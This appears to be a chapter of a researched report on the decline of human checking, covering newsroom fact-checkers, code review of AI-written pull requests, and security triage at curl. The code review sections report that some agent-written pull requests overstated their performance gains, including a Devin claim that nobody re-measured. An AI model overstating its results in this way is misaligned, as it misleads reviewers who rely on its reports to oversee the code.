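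Only 34% of the outlets assigned checking to designated fact-checkers, and another 15% assigned it to copy editors. The remaining half or so relied mostly on writers and editors to check their own work. Stories republished or summarised from other organisations were the cheapest content to produce and the least checked, and about half of the outlets that ran them did not check them at all.

These surveys are good evidence that coverage and depth fell as publishing moved online. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker, because none of them measured the number of errors per article before and after the cuts. We therefore don't know how many more mistakes reached readers.

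### External fact-checking grew, then stalled

While newspapers and magazines were cutting their internal checkers, organisations that check public claims were multiplying. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre that counts such projects worldwide, found about 180 at the end of 2016 and a peak of 464 in 2024. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) reported 437 on June 1, 2026. In 2025 more than 30 projects stopped and 10 started. One that stopped was the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column, which the paper dropped after nearly 20 years when its author, Glenn Kessler, took a buyout.

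The growth in fact-checking projects did little to replace the lost internal checkers. External fact-checkers check a small number of prominent claims and would rarely deal with a wrong date in a magazine profile or a reporter's misreading of a document. The number of projects is also a poor guide to the number of people, because most of the organisations are small. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 62% of the 141 organisations surveyed had ten or fewer full-time employees.

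Publishers pay for their own internal checks, while for years social media companies and charitable foundations paid for external ones. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest fact-checking programme of any of these companies. In January 2025 it announced that it would end the programme in the United States, although the programme continued elsewhere.

The effects were widespread because so many organisations relied on one customer. Meta supplied 45.5% of the average organisation's revenue in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025. Of the 85 organisations that answered a question about their dependence on Meta's programme, about 38% got more than half their income from it. Other funders also cut back. TikTok's share of average revenue fell from 11.9% to 5.1%, and the closure of the US foreign aid agency, USAID, reduced media funding around the world.

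| Change reported by organisations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |

About three-quarters of the organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75% to 56%, and the share fell for every other topic on the list too. Yet 62% reported a larger audience than the year before. Demand from readers did not protect the checkers' jobs because readers provided little of the income. Donations and memberships were a minor source, and 96% of the organisations put no fact-checks behind a paywall. The survey went only to organisations still in the network, so it excludes those that had already closed.

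### Why newsrooms cut back

Generative AI came too late to cause most of the decline. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Newsroom jobs at US newspapers had already fallen by well over half, from 74,410 in 2006 to 30,820 in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center's *Employment in newspaper newsrooms*. Proofreading jobs fell from 25,310 in 2002 to 11,270 in May 2011 and 5,490 in May 2023, so about 96% of the payroll jobs lost between 2002 and 2025 had gone by the spring after ChatGPT's release. The number fell another 17% by May 2025, roughly the same yearly pace as between 2002 and 2011, so there is no clear sign that the decline sped up.

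Lost revenue, especially from advertising, best explains why newspapers shrank. Poynter (2013) reported that newsrooms lost about 18,400 jobs between 2000 and 2012, 13,500 of them in the recession years of 2007 to 2009. MediaPost's *Newsroom Headcounts Fall Again* found that newsroom staff fell over a decade in almost exactly the same proportion as the whole newspaper workforce, including sales, printing and distribution. Most copy editors who lost their jobs in those years therefore lost them in cuts across the whole workforce, so their losses alone do not show that publishers considered checking expendable.

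The additional loss among copy editors needs a separate explanation. It supports the premise that employers cut separate checking roles when budgets tighten, but more weakly than the 46% figure would. A newspaper can still come out on time without copy editors, but not without reporters. Cutting copy editors also saves money immediately, while the effect on quality may be hard to see. Fred Vultee, a journalism professor, found that readers rate edited articles higher for quality and value. But he told Vento that they mind poor organisation and unanswered questions much more than lapses of style. If so, publishers could save on some of a copy desk's work without readers noticing, though they would also lose the person most likely to spot an unanswered question.

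Falling advertising revenue cannot explain the loss of proofreading jobs outside publishing. The number of proofreaders in other industries fell by 83% between 2002 and 2025, slightly more than in publishing. Legal services, which do not depend on advertising revenue, employed 1,290 proofreaders in 2002 and 170 in 2025. Better software may have replaced them, or employers may have given the work to freelancers or to whoever wrote the document. The job counts do not show which of these happened.

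Faster research tools probably reduced the need for magazine fact-checkers. Robert Scheffler of *Esquire* recalled sharing one computer and one news database account with seven other people in the late 1990s, and said his department lost many people once information became easier to find. But better tools don't fully explain the cuts, because some departments also began checking less. Scheffler's team stopped checking some pages when it last shrank, and other checkers described dropping whole kinds of verification. Nobody recorded magazine fact-checkers' numbers, hours and budgets over the years when both the tools and the finances changed, so it is impossible to say how many jobs were lost to each.

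The effect of growing volume is easier to separate from the effect of better tools. Checkers at *Wired* had the same internet for print features and web stories, but they generally checked only the print features. The magazine's deputy managing editor said this was because it lacked the staff and because a story pitched in the morning might go live that afternoon. The publisher's overall financial health cannot explain the difference either, since it published both editions. But a web article typically also earned less advertising money than a printed one, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of volume and speed from the effect of lower revenue per article.

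Publishers can also fix online errors after publication, which makes mistakes less expensive. Tim De Chant, a digital editor at the science programme *NOVA*, told Borel and colleagues that changing something after a broadcast or a print run was extraordinarily expensive, whereas a web page could be updated quickly. Some sites also leave part of the checking to unpaid readers after publication. *Gizmodo*, for example, credits commenters who correctly point out errors.

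Correcting errors after publication works only if somebody notices them and the publisher tells people who have already read the article. A 2007 study of ten daily newspapers, which Borel and colleagues cite, found that 97% of errors went uncorrected. In the 2010 magazine survey, 54% of respondents said that sites where web editors chose the content fixed errors without telling readers. Readers who saw the original version would go on believing it. The publisher saves the cost of the check while its readers bear much of the harm from the mistake, as Catalini and colleagues' model of unchecked work predicts.

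*Wired*, *Mother Jones* and Segal's team made exceptions for legally sensitive online stories, checking them more closely even though they faced the same deadlines as other online stories and were just as easy to correct. A correction does not necessarily prevent a lawsuit, so the publisher could still have to pay for a mistake. This also suggests that publishers check more when an error would cost them more, although interviews with a few well-known magazines cannot show how large the effect is.

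## What is happening to human code review

Software companies mostly can't reduce checking by laying off checkers, as newspapers and magazines could, because the people who review code also write it. If code review declined, the records of individual changes would show that people read a smaller share of them or left fewer comments on each. Open-source projects publish these records, and one company has given researchers access to its own.

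Code review is supposed to catch defects, spread knowledge of the code and make someone besides the author answerable for a change. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, that linked participation in reviews to software quality. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as linking higher review coverage, wider participation and more expert reviewers to fewer defects after release. These findings are correlations, and most date from before AI agents. A team under pressure may review less and also write worse code, in which case more reviewing alone would not remove the defects.

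### A company that doubled its output

A study by He and colleagues provides the fullest record of what happens to code review when output jumps. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company they studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, excluding those from bot accounts. Usage logs from two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, show the month each developer began using AI. The researchers could therefore compare the change in each developer's output after that month with the change in colleagues' output over the same period.

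The average active developer at the company studied opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI may not account for all of that rise. The main estimate, which controls for anything that affected the whole company in a given month, is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Only about 12% of the extra output came as soon as developers started using the tools, and the rest built up as they used them more. The link between heavier use and this later increase is a correlation, since a developer who ships more code also accumulates more AI-written code.

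The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, even though a numerical target gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than the total. Reviewers therefore had more to read, but nobody measured the value of the extra code.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to about 84%. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%.

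If volume grew 3.1 times and output per active developer grew 2.1 times, the number of active developers grew about 1.5 times, as did the number of reviewers. Each reviewer therefore had more to review because developers were producing about twice as much, not because other reviewers had withdrawn.

### The same figures per 100 pull requests

Percentages can mislead when the total is growing fast. The company's developers opened about 310 pull requests in April 2026 for every 100 they opened in early 2025. Multiplying those totals by the shares gives the following counts.

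| Pull requests | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 310 | 3.1 times |
| With any human review | 89 | 211 | 2.4 times |
| With a substantive human review | 39 | 65 | 1.7 times |
| With silent approval only | 50 | 146 | 2.9 times |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 | 9 times |
| With an AI review | 19 | 260 | 14 times |

People at this company therefore checked far more changes than before and commented on more of them, but they checked a smaller share of the total. Of the 210 additional pull requests, about 26 got a substantive review, 96 got a silent approval and 88 got no human review.

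The baselines match only roughly, because He and colleagues measure the growth in volume from January–April 2025 but do not date the starting shares of 89%, 39% and 19%. This hardly affects the main result. Even if people had reviewed every pull request at the start, the number they reviewed would have more than doubled, from 100 to 211. The number of substantive reviews would have fallen only if their starting share had been above 65%, and the highest share among merged pull requests before the target was about 48%. The ninefold growth in changes without human review is less certain, since it would be fivefold if people had reviewed only 80% at the start.

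He et al. say that the load per reviewer doubled, but they measure load as the number of pull requests per reviewer, including those that no person reviewed. The number each reviewer handled grew about 1.6-fold (2.4 divided by 1.5). Most of that increase was in silent approvals, which roughly doubled per reviewer, while substantive reviews rose by only about a tenth. In the researchers' direct count, the median reviewer likewise commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

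Three commented reviews a month may be close to the most a busy engineer is willing or able to do. Alternatively, AI tools may have already raised the obvious points, leaving people less to add. The count of comments cannot show which explanation is right, and it does not account for the growing size of each change.

### First a queue, then a bypass

Delays grew before review coverage fell very far. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from the first saved work to the merge, and the slowest tenth of those with a substantive human review took at least 114 hours. The overall figure fell in early 2026, but the slowest tenth of substantively reviewed changes still took at least 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company caught up by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful review, and late in the period it began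 to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

For some months this company let work wait for a reviewer, then decided that many changes didn't need one. This case is relevant to whether firms skip expensive checks, as Catalini and colleagues expect, or treat checking as essential.

The volume of code may not have been the only reason. The company was also adopting AI reviewers over the same months, and might have replaced some human review with them even if output had stayed the same. He et al. describe the review figures but do not estimate a cause, because they have only a single monthly series from one company.

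Reviewers do not seem to have let AI-written changes through more easily than others. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. The fall in coverage probably had more to do with the amount of work and the company's rules than with who or what wrote a particular change.

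Other companies may see smaller shifts. This company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, many new code repositories and a public target, so the researchers consider its productivity gain closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

### Conflicting figures from public projects

Data from GitHub seem at first to show much worse neglect. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, and found that 61% had no recorded review by either a human or an AI. Later papers sometimes misquote this figure as the share without human review. Only 16% of the pull requests had any visible human participation.

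Agent-written pull requests were reviewed slightly more often than human-written ones in the repositories for which Duma and colleagues had both kinds, at 71% against 65%. People visibly took part in 30% of the agent-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. The low overall review rate comes from the remaining repositories, where about 74% of agent-written pull requests had no review. Without human-written pull requests from those repositories, we can't tell whether their owners neglect agents' work in particular or seldom review anything.

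People participated equally in reviewing both kinds of change, but they reviewed agent-written ones in less depth. About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. People wrote 0.43 comments per agent-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one, excluding those instructions and messages to other automated tools. Some of the remaining comments were just "thanks" or "looks good to me", so the amount of criticism was even lower.

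Duma and colleagues also had to count every pull request without comments as unreviewed, including any that someone had silently approved. At He and colleagues' company, this rule would have put human review before the surge at about 39% instead of 89%. The 30% on GitHub therefore measures how often people commented and is weak evidence of how often they looked at the code.

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite of the company's trend. In the full pull request history of a sample of public repositories, the share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026. The rate for human-written changes held steady at about 14%. Duma and colleagues' data end in July 2025, so they describe the period when merging without human review was most common.

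The simplest explanation is that developers first tried agents casually and then applied their normal rules to them. Another possibility is that the mix of projects using agents changed. If hobbyists adopted agents first and larger teams with strict review rules came later, the average would improve even if no individual project became more careful.

The company also started with a much higher review rate than the public projects. Its share of changes without human review then rose from 11% to 32%. The public projects at first reviewed less than half of their merged agent-written changes, and later reviewed a larger share. Neither trend will necessarily continue, and the two review rates could converge.

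The comparison with human-written changes also depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as author or reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues report that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, while the comparable share for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agent-written changes have a higher rate of independent review than human-written ones if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and a lower rate if the developer counts as the author.

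Both choices are defensible, but they suit different purposes. The developer did not write the code and may well notice a coding mistake. They are less likely to notice a misunderstanding of the task, because their own instructions may have caused it. Their reading of the code also does little to spread knowledge of it, since no second person learns about the change.

### Do reviewers become more lenient?

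A project can review a larger share of its changes while each reviewer becomes less demanding. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers became less demanding, using 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub. These people approved 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half.

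The shift is larger between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on particular lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues think that habit explains this better than justified trust. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, and the researchers argue that people with good reasons to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But better code would produce the same pattern, because even careful reviewers would find fewer faults to comment on. The researchers had no measure of whether the agents' code improved, and they acknowledge that the agents received updates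 during those months.

In the same repositories, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so a general relaxation of standards is unlikely. But their comparison with human-written changes also cannot show whether reviewers became complacent about agents or the agents improved, because either one would raise approvals for agent-written changes alone.

A better test separates each reviewer's experience from the calendar date. If new versions of the agents were the cause, approval should rise with the date for new and experienced reviewers alike. Yu and colleagues found that approval rose with experience and hardly at all with the date, which is some evidence for habit. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Approval may also rise with experience because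 users learn to give agents clearer instructions and get better code.

The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes time in the queue, so the increase could reflect a growing backlog and is not evidence that reviewers read more slowly or more carefully.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a later analysis of the same reviews, weakens the case that people stopped paying attention. It measured the language of 10,104 comments, including how varied the vocabulary was, how often comments referred to specific code and whether they asked for action. None of the measures declined steadily as reviewers gained experience, and the average length stayed between about 16 and 20 words. Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were as specific as before. A manager who checked only the wording of comments for signs of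 fatigue would therefore have missed the rise in approvals.

The two findings are compatible, although Agarwal and colleagues describe theirs as the opposite of Yu and colleagues'. Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of merged changes that anyone reviewed, while Yu and colleagues measured how often regular reviewers approved the changes they looked at. The study periods also barely overlap. The reviews Yu and colleagues studied end in July 2025, before the share of unreviewed agent-written changes began to fall.

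### What gets through

Fewer comments would matter less if reviewers still caught the faults. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly as human review coverage fell. Reversals per developer rose by about 1.4 times, but total output per developer rose by about 1.8 times in the same model.

The researchers also looked at later bug fixes. In the week after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, and 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. The difference between the two figures is too small to distinguish from chance, so these developers were apparently busier in general.

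That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that quality held up. Someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverses the change, and a company where fewer people read the code may take longer to notice. The measures also miss outages and code that works today but will be hard to modify. The growing use of AI review may have made up for some of the lost human review, though how well such tools can do that is a separate question.

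The results from public projects are less reassuring. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged changes from the first half of 2025 for 30 days. It used an AI model, tested against human judgements, to decide whether later fixes to the same files repaired something the first change had introduced. About 3.7% of agent-written changes needed such a fix, compared with 2.3% of human-written ones. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

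So reviewers, where there were any, let through more faults per agent-written change. The data do not show whether the agents produced more faults to begin with or people checked their work less closely. The result is compatible with the company's stable reversal rate, because many of the company's AI-written changes came from later, more capable tools, and a small fix does not require undoing the original change.

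Looking for fixes reveals only the faults that someone later found. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) checked more directly, by running the code again. They tested whether 30 merged changes, in which an agent had tried to make a program faster or less wasteful, delivered the improvements their descriptions claimed. Eighteen did, three improved performance by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that the project's tests did not cover.

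One of the merged changes in their wider sample shows how this can happen. An agent called Devin reported that it had cut a calculation in a scheduling program from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Three minutes later a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, suggested a stricter limit for the accompanying speed test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it was opened. Most of these studies' measures would count this as a substantive review, because two people took part and one made a useful comment. But nobody reported measuring the speed again, and the pull request contains no sign that either maintainer checked its main claim.

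Qi and colleagues also found that maintainers' acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70% as an agent built up a record of merged work in a repository, while the presence of tests or measurements made no detectable difference. Relying on a good record is a sensible way to save time, but it works less well for claims that earlier merges never tested.

Thirty changes of one specialised kind are a small sample, and Qi and colleagues did not rerun human-written changes for comparison. Speed is also harder to verify by reading than most properties of code, so human reviewers might have missed the same failures in a colleague's work.

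### Who does the additional reviewing

A rise in total reviews can hide an uneven burden on reviewers. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied the first version of GitHub Copilot, a June 2021 preview that officially supported only five programming languages. On Microsoft's open-source projects, they compared people working in those languages with people working in other languages, from a year before the release to a year after it.

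After the release, contributors in the most active quarter reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits, while those in the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits. Pull requests also needed 2.4% more revision after submission. Xu and colleagues conclude that newcomers produced more code and that experienced contributors had to give up some of their own programming to check and correct it.

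The researchers calculate that an experienced contributor took on about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. The direction of both changes is plausible, but the amounts do not fit together very well, because ten reviews would rarely take as long as 164 commits. Longer discussions and other maintenance might account for part of the difference, and some of these people may have moved to work outside the projects in the sample.

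The researchers also couldn't see who used Copilot, and an autocomplete tool from 2021 is a poor guide to the effect of agents that write whole changes. At the company He and colleagues studied, senior engineers opened about 42% more pull requests after adopting AI, and staff engineers, who are more senior, opened about 39% more. The engineers best qualified to review other people's changes were therefore also producing more code that needed review.

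Open-source maintainers can also turn work away. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners with experience of code review. Few would reject a change just because AI wrote it. They wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, tests beyond the automatic ones and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, they were more likely to postpone the review or refuse the change. Refusing some changes helps maintainers review the rest thoroughly, but it may put newcomers at a disadvantage. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 repositories that estimated an 18% fall in the rate at which projects merged work from one-time contributors.

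### Letting changes through without a human reviewer

The company that He and colleagues describe went part of the way towards making human review optional, but most public projects with written rules on AI contributions require human involvement. According to research that Rahman and colleagues cite, 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories had such a policy. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI assistance and 74% required human involvement, although this can mean only that the contributor must understand the code, not that a second person must review it.

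Agarwal and colleagues searched 3,100 articles, blog posts and Reddit discussions for arguments for and against dropping the requirement. They treat this material as opinion, not as a record of what teams do, because some of the writers sell AI review tools and some of the texts may be AI-generated.

The most common argument for dropping human code review is that if agents produce thousands of lines an hour, people cannot read them all, and requiring them to will only lead them to approve code they haven't read. Supporters would rather have people examine the design, the tests and how the finished software behaves. One of them wrote, "We are not reviewing the recipe. We are tasting the dish." Supporters also like that an AI reviewer can respond within minutes.

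Opponents reply that testing the behaviour leaves nobody who understands the code. "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it," one wrote. Others complained that AI reviewers catch style problems but miss faults that appear only under heavy load. Junior programmers also learn from discussing changes with senior ones, and AI reviewers seldom teach that way.

How much a team loses by replacing silent approvals with AI review depends largely on how carefully its reviewers had read the code. At the company in He and colleagues' study, about half of all pull requests were silently approved even before the surge. If most of those approvals followed only a glance, the replacement would let few extra defects through, though it would still remove a person who had put their name to the change. If reviewers had read the code and found nothing wrong, the company is giving up real checking.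 Examining a sample of old silent approvals, including some with known faults, would help show how carefully reviewers had read the code.

Many of the practitioners favour a compromise in which people review only risky changes, such as those affecting security or payments, and automated checks handle the rest. This makes sense if reviewers' attention is scarce, because people could review fewer changes without an equal loss of safety. But somebody has to decide which changes are risky before anyone has read them closely. A change that looked routine but had a serious fault would go through without human review, and it would count as a success in the figures on speed.

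## Security review and documentation

A team that reserves human review for risky changes will rely more on its security specialists, and software companies had few of them even before AI agents. Many companies also employ technical writers, who write the manuals and reference pages that explain what the software should do. Both jobs are usually separate from programming, so an employer can cut them.

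### What a security reviewer does

An ordinary reviewer mostly asks whether a change does what its author intended. A security reviewer asks what an attacker could make it do.

Suppose a team wants to let users upload a profile picture. Before anyone writes the code, the security reviewer works out who might misuse the feature and how. This is called threat modelling. Someone could upload a program disguised as a picture, a file big enough to fill the disk, or a file whose name makes the server overwrite something important. The reviewer later reads the parts of the change that deal with these dangers, such as the code that decides where to save the file. After release, outsiders may report flaws that the team missed, and somebody has to triage the reports by reproducing each problem, deciding whether an attacker could use it, judging its severity and choosing what to fix first.

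The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running study of how companies organise this work, indicates how few specialists there are. In its 2019 edition, companies had an average of one software security group member for every 73 developers, according to Security Boulevard's *BSIMM10 by the numbers* (2019). The average group had 13 people.

Synopsys, a software company that has published the study, describes a later edition as covering 11,100 security professionals who help 270,000 developers, or one for every 24. This figure probably includes a wider range of security staff than the central groups in the 2019 ratio, so it is not evidence that staffing tripled.

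At the rates He and colleagues recorded, 73 developers would have opened about 1,550 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 3,230 in April 2026. A specialist who spent 160 hours a month reading only these would have had about six minutes for each in early 2025 and three in April 2026. The calculation is only an illustration because it combines figures from different companies, but it shows why specialists read a small selection. Their coverage depends on how well other people or automated tools pick out the risky changes. The staffing ratios don't show what share of changes specialists read, or what share of the risky ones they miss.

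### From worthless reports to too many good ones

Some of the best first-hand evidence on triage comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that has many billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, often writes publicly about the project's workload.

The project used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. During 2025, AI made it easy to write reports that looked expert but were worthless. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that attributed a vulnerability to a nonexistent function and included details of a crash that never happened. The project ended the bounty on February 1, 2026.

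In March, curl went back to accepting reports through HackerOne, a platform for disclosing vulnerabilities, and found that the junk had almost disappeared. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), an April post on Stenberg's blog, reported that 15–16% of submissions were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate of earlier years. In an informal social media poll, people from over 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had noticed the same trend, though such a poll can't show how common it is.

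The better reports created more work. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist but has to understand a plausible one before rejecting it. Stenberg estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days, and longer for better reports, but that fixing a confirmed problem is usually quick. In late October, about ten new reports a day came in for several days running, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for October 24, 2026. If each took four hours to assess, the team would have needed 40 hours a day, or five people working full time.

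The maintainers responded by refusing all vulnerability reports from July 1 to August 3, as they had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). *What the bliss taught us* (2026) later described the experience as "fine". The pause protected the maintainers from overwork, but any flaws remained in the program during that time, and attackers could use the same AI tools to look for them.

From October 26, curl required people to submit reports of low and medium severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explained that over 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity. He hoped outsiders would help assess the reports and check the fixes. He acknowledged that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix.

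The project made a similar change for code. After AI-assisted pull requests rose steeply, it limited each contributor to two open at a time. Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had produced, which would mean the maintainers were the first people to understand them.

### Forty-five reports in one email

In late October a curl maintainer signed the project up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that uses AI to search open-source code for vulnerabilities. On November 5 the service sent the team 45 reports in a single email. Stenberg (2026) recorded the maintainers' assessment of the reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

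| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security risk | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, but the maintainers agreed that only five were vulnerabilities. The completely wrong report had the issue backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability it described. Some of the other suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. By November 18, the team had still not dealt with 11 of the bugs or begun to analyse 23 ordinary bugs from the same email.

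The 11% confirmation rate is lower than April's 15–16%, but the two are not directly comparable because curl had tightened its definition of a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg's reason for the change is sensible. Many AI-found flaws require strange combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use, and announcing them as vulnerabilities makes work for curl's users as well as its maintainers. But because overloaded checkers have changed what they count, part of any future fall in confirmed vulnerabilities may come from the stricter definition rather than from safer code.

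One project with unusually strict quality standards cannot represent all of open source, but a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers suggests that overload is common, at least among large projects. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that maintainers' main worry about AI-assisted work was burnout in projects with more than 50 contributors and code quality in smaller ones. Three in four maintainers used AI tools to help vet submissions.

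### More patches to install

A patch protects users only once they install it, and a bank or government agency needs to test it first in case it breaks something else. When flaws become easier to find, many organizations have more patches to test and install at once. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to figures from the security firm Qualys reported in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026).

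That figure counts the flaws Microsoft fixed, not the patches its customers had yet to install. The evidence of a backlog among customers is much weaker. An anonymous source at one large bank told reporters that the bank was rushing to address a large number of patches and had a lot of work left.

Most flaws turn out not to be urgent. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%. The true share is probably higher, since some attacks go unnoticed. Nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, so skilled people have to spend time deciding which patches to install first.

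Organisations can also save time by testing less. Yuval Itzchakov, chief technology officer of the security company A Security, said that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Organisations may still check every patch, but less thoroughly.

In November 2026, some officials and security experts linked this rush to a string of technology outages. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gave the explanations available for each outage.

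| Organisation | What went wrong | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information went offline | "Scheduled routine maintenance"; the director of national intelligence blamed patching |
| Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools failed worldwide | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions were delayed | A software bug |
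| Apple | The App Store and other services went down | An internal update |

The NSA's outage has the clearest connection to AI. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and organisations hurried to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the patching. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI, but did not explain what the original network fix was for. The government found no sign that the outages were linked.

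The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* therefore goes too far when it treats patches for AI-found flaws as the apparent cause of the whole series. The NSA case is also weak evidence of a shortage of checkers, because even a carefully tested patch can break an old system. The case does show that leaving a flaw unpatched and patching it in a hurry both carry risks, so an organisation can't solve the problem by installing every patch at once.

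AI could eventually relieve some of this pressure by writing and testing the patches as well. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was not yet quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them, and the patches suggested for curl are consistent with his assessment.

### Whether security teams are shrinking

Surveys of security staff do not show a collapse like the one among proofreaders. In 2025 the professional association ISACA found that 55% of cybersecurity teams considered themselves understaffed and 65% had unfilled posts. The changes from 2024 were mixed.

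| Answers to ISACA's survey | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Team is understaffed | 61% | 55% |
| Budget is too small | 59% | 53% |
| Expect the budget to rise | 47% | 41% |
| Train other staff to move into security | 41% | 29% |

The training figures come from ISACA (2025) and the others from Infosecurity Magazine's *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions*. Fewer teams felt understaffed, but employers were also doing less to develop new specialists. That matters because 46% of respondents said more than half of their security staff had come from other fields.

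US job postings for cybersecurity then fell by 26% in 2026, to their lowest level in four years, according to data from the recruitment company CyberSN reported in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026). Postings for leadership roles fell particularly sharply. Compliance jobs, which involve making sure an organisation follows security rules, made up a growing share of the remaining postings, according to *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026).

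*AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (SC Media, 2026) summarises a report on the G7 countries by the AI Workforce Consortium, which found that senior cybersecurity roles had grown by 65% and junior ones by 5.9%. This growth is hard to reconcile with a fall of a quarter in US postings, since the United States is the largest economy in the G7. The two organisations may have counted different kinds of advertisements over different periods. The gap between senior and junior hiring may be the more useful finding, because a comparison within one set of data depends less on how the researchers collected it.

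Job postings are a poor measure of how many people work in security. They count new openings, so they can fall because people are staying in their jobs, because employers have stopped replacing those who leave, or because employers are advertising fewer posts they never expected to fill. Calling a team understaffed is also a judgement about its workload, so a team can grow and still feel more short of people than before.

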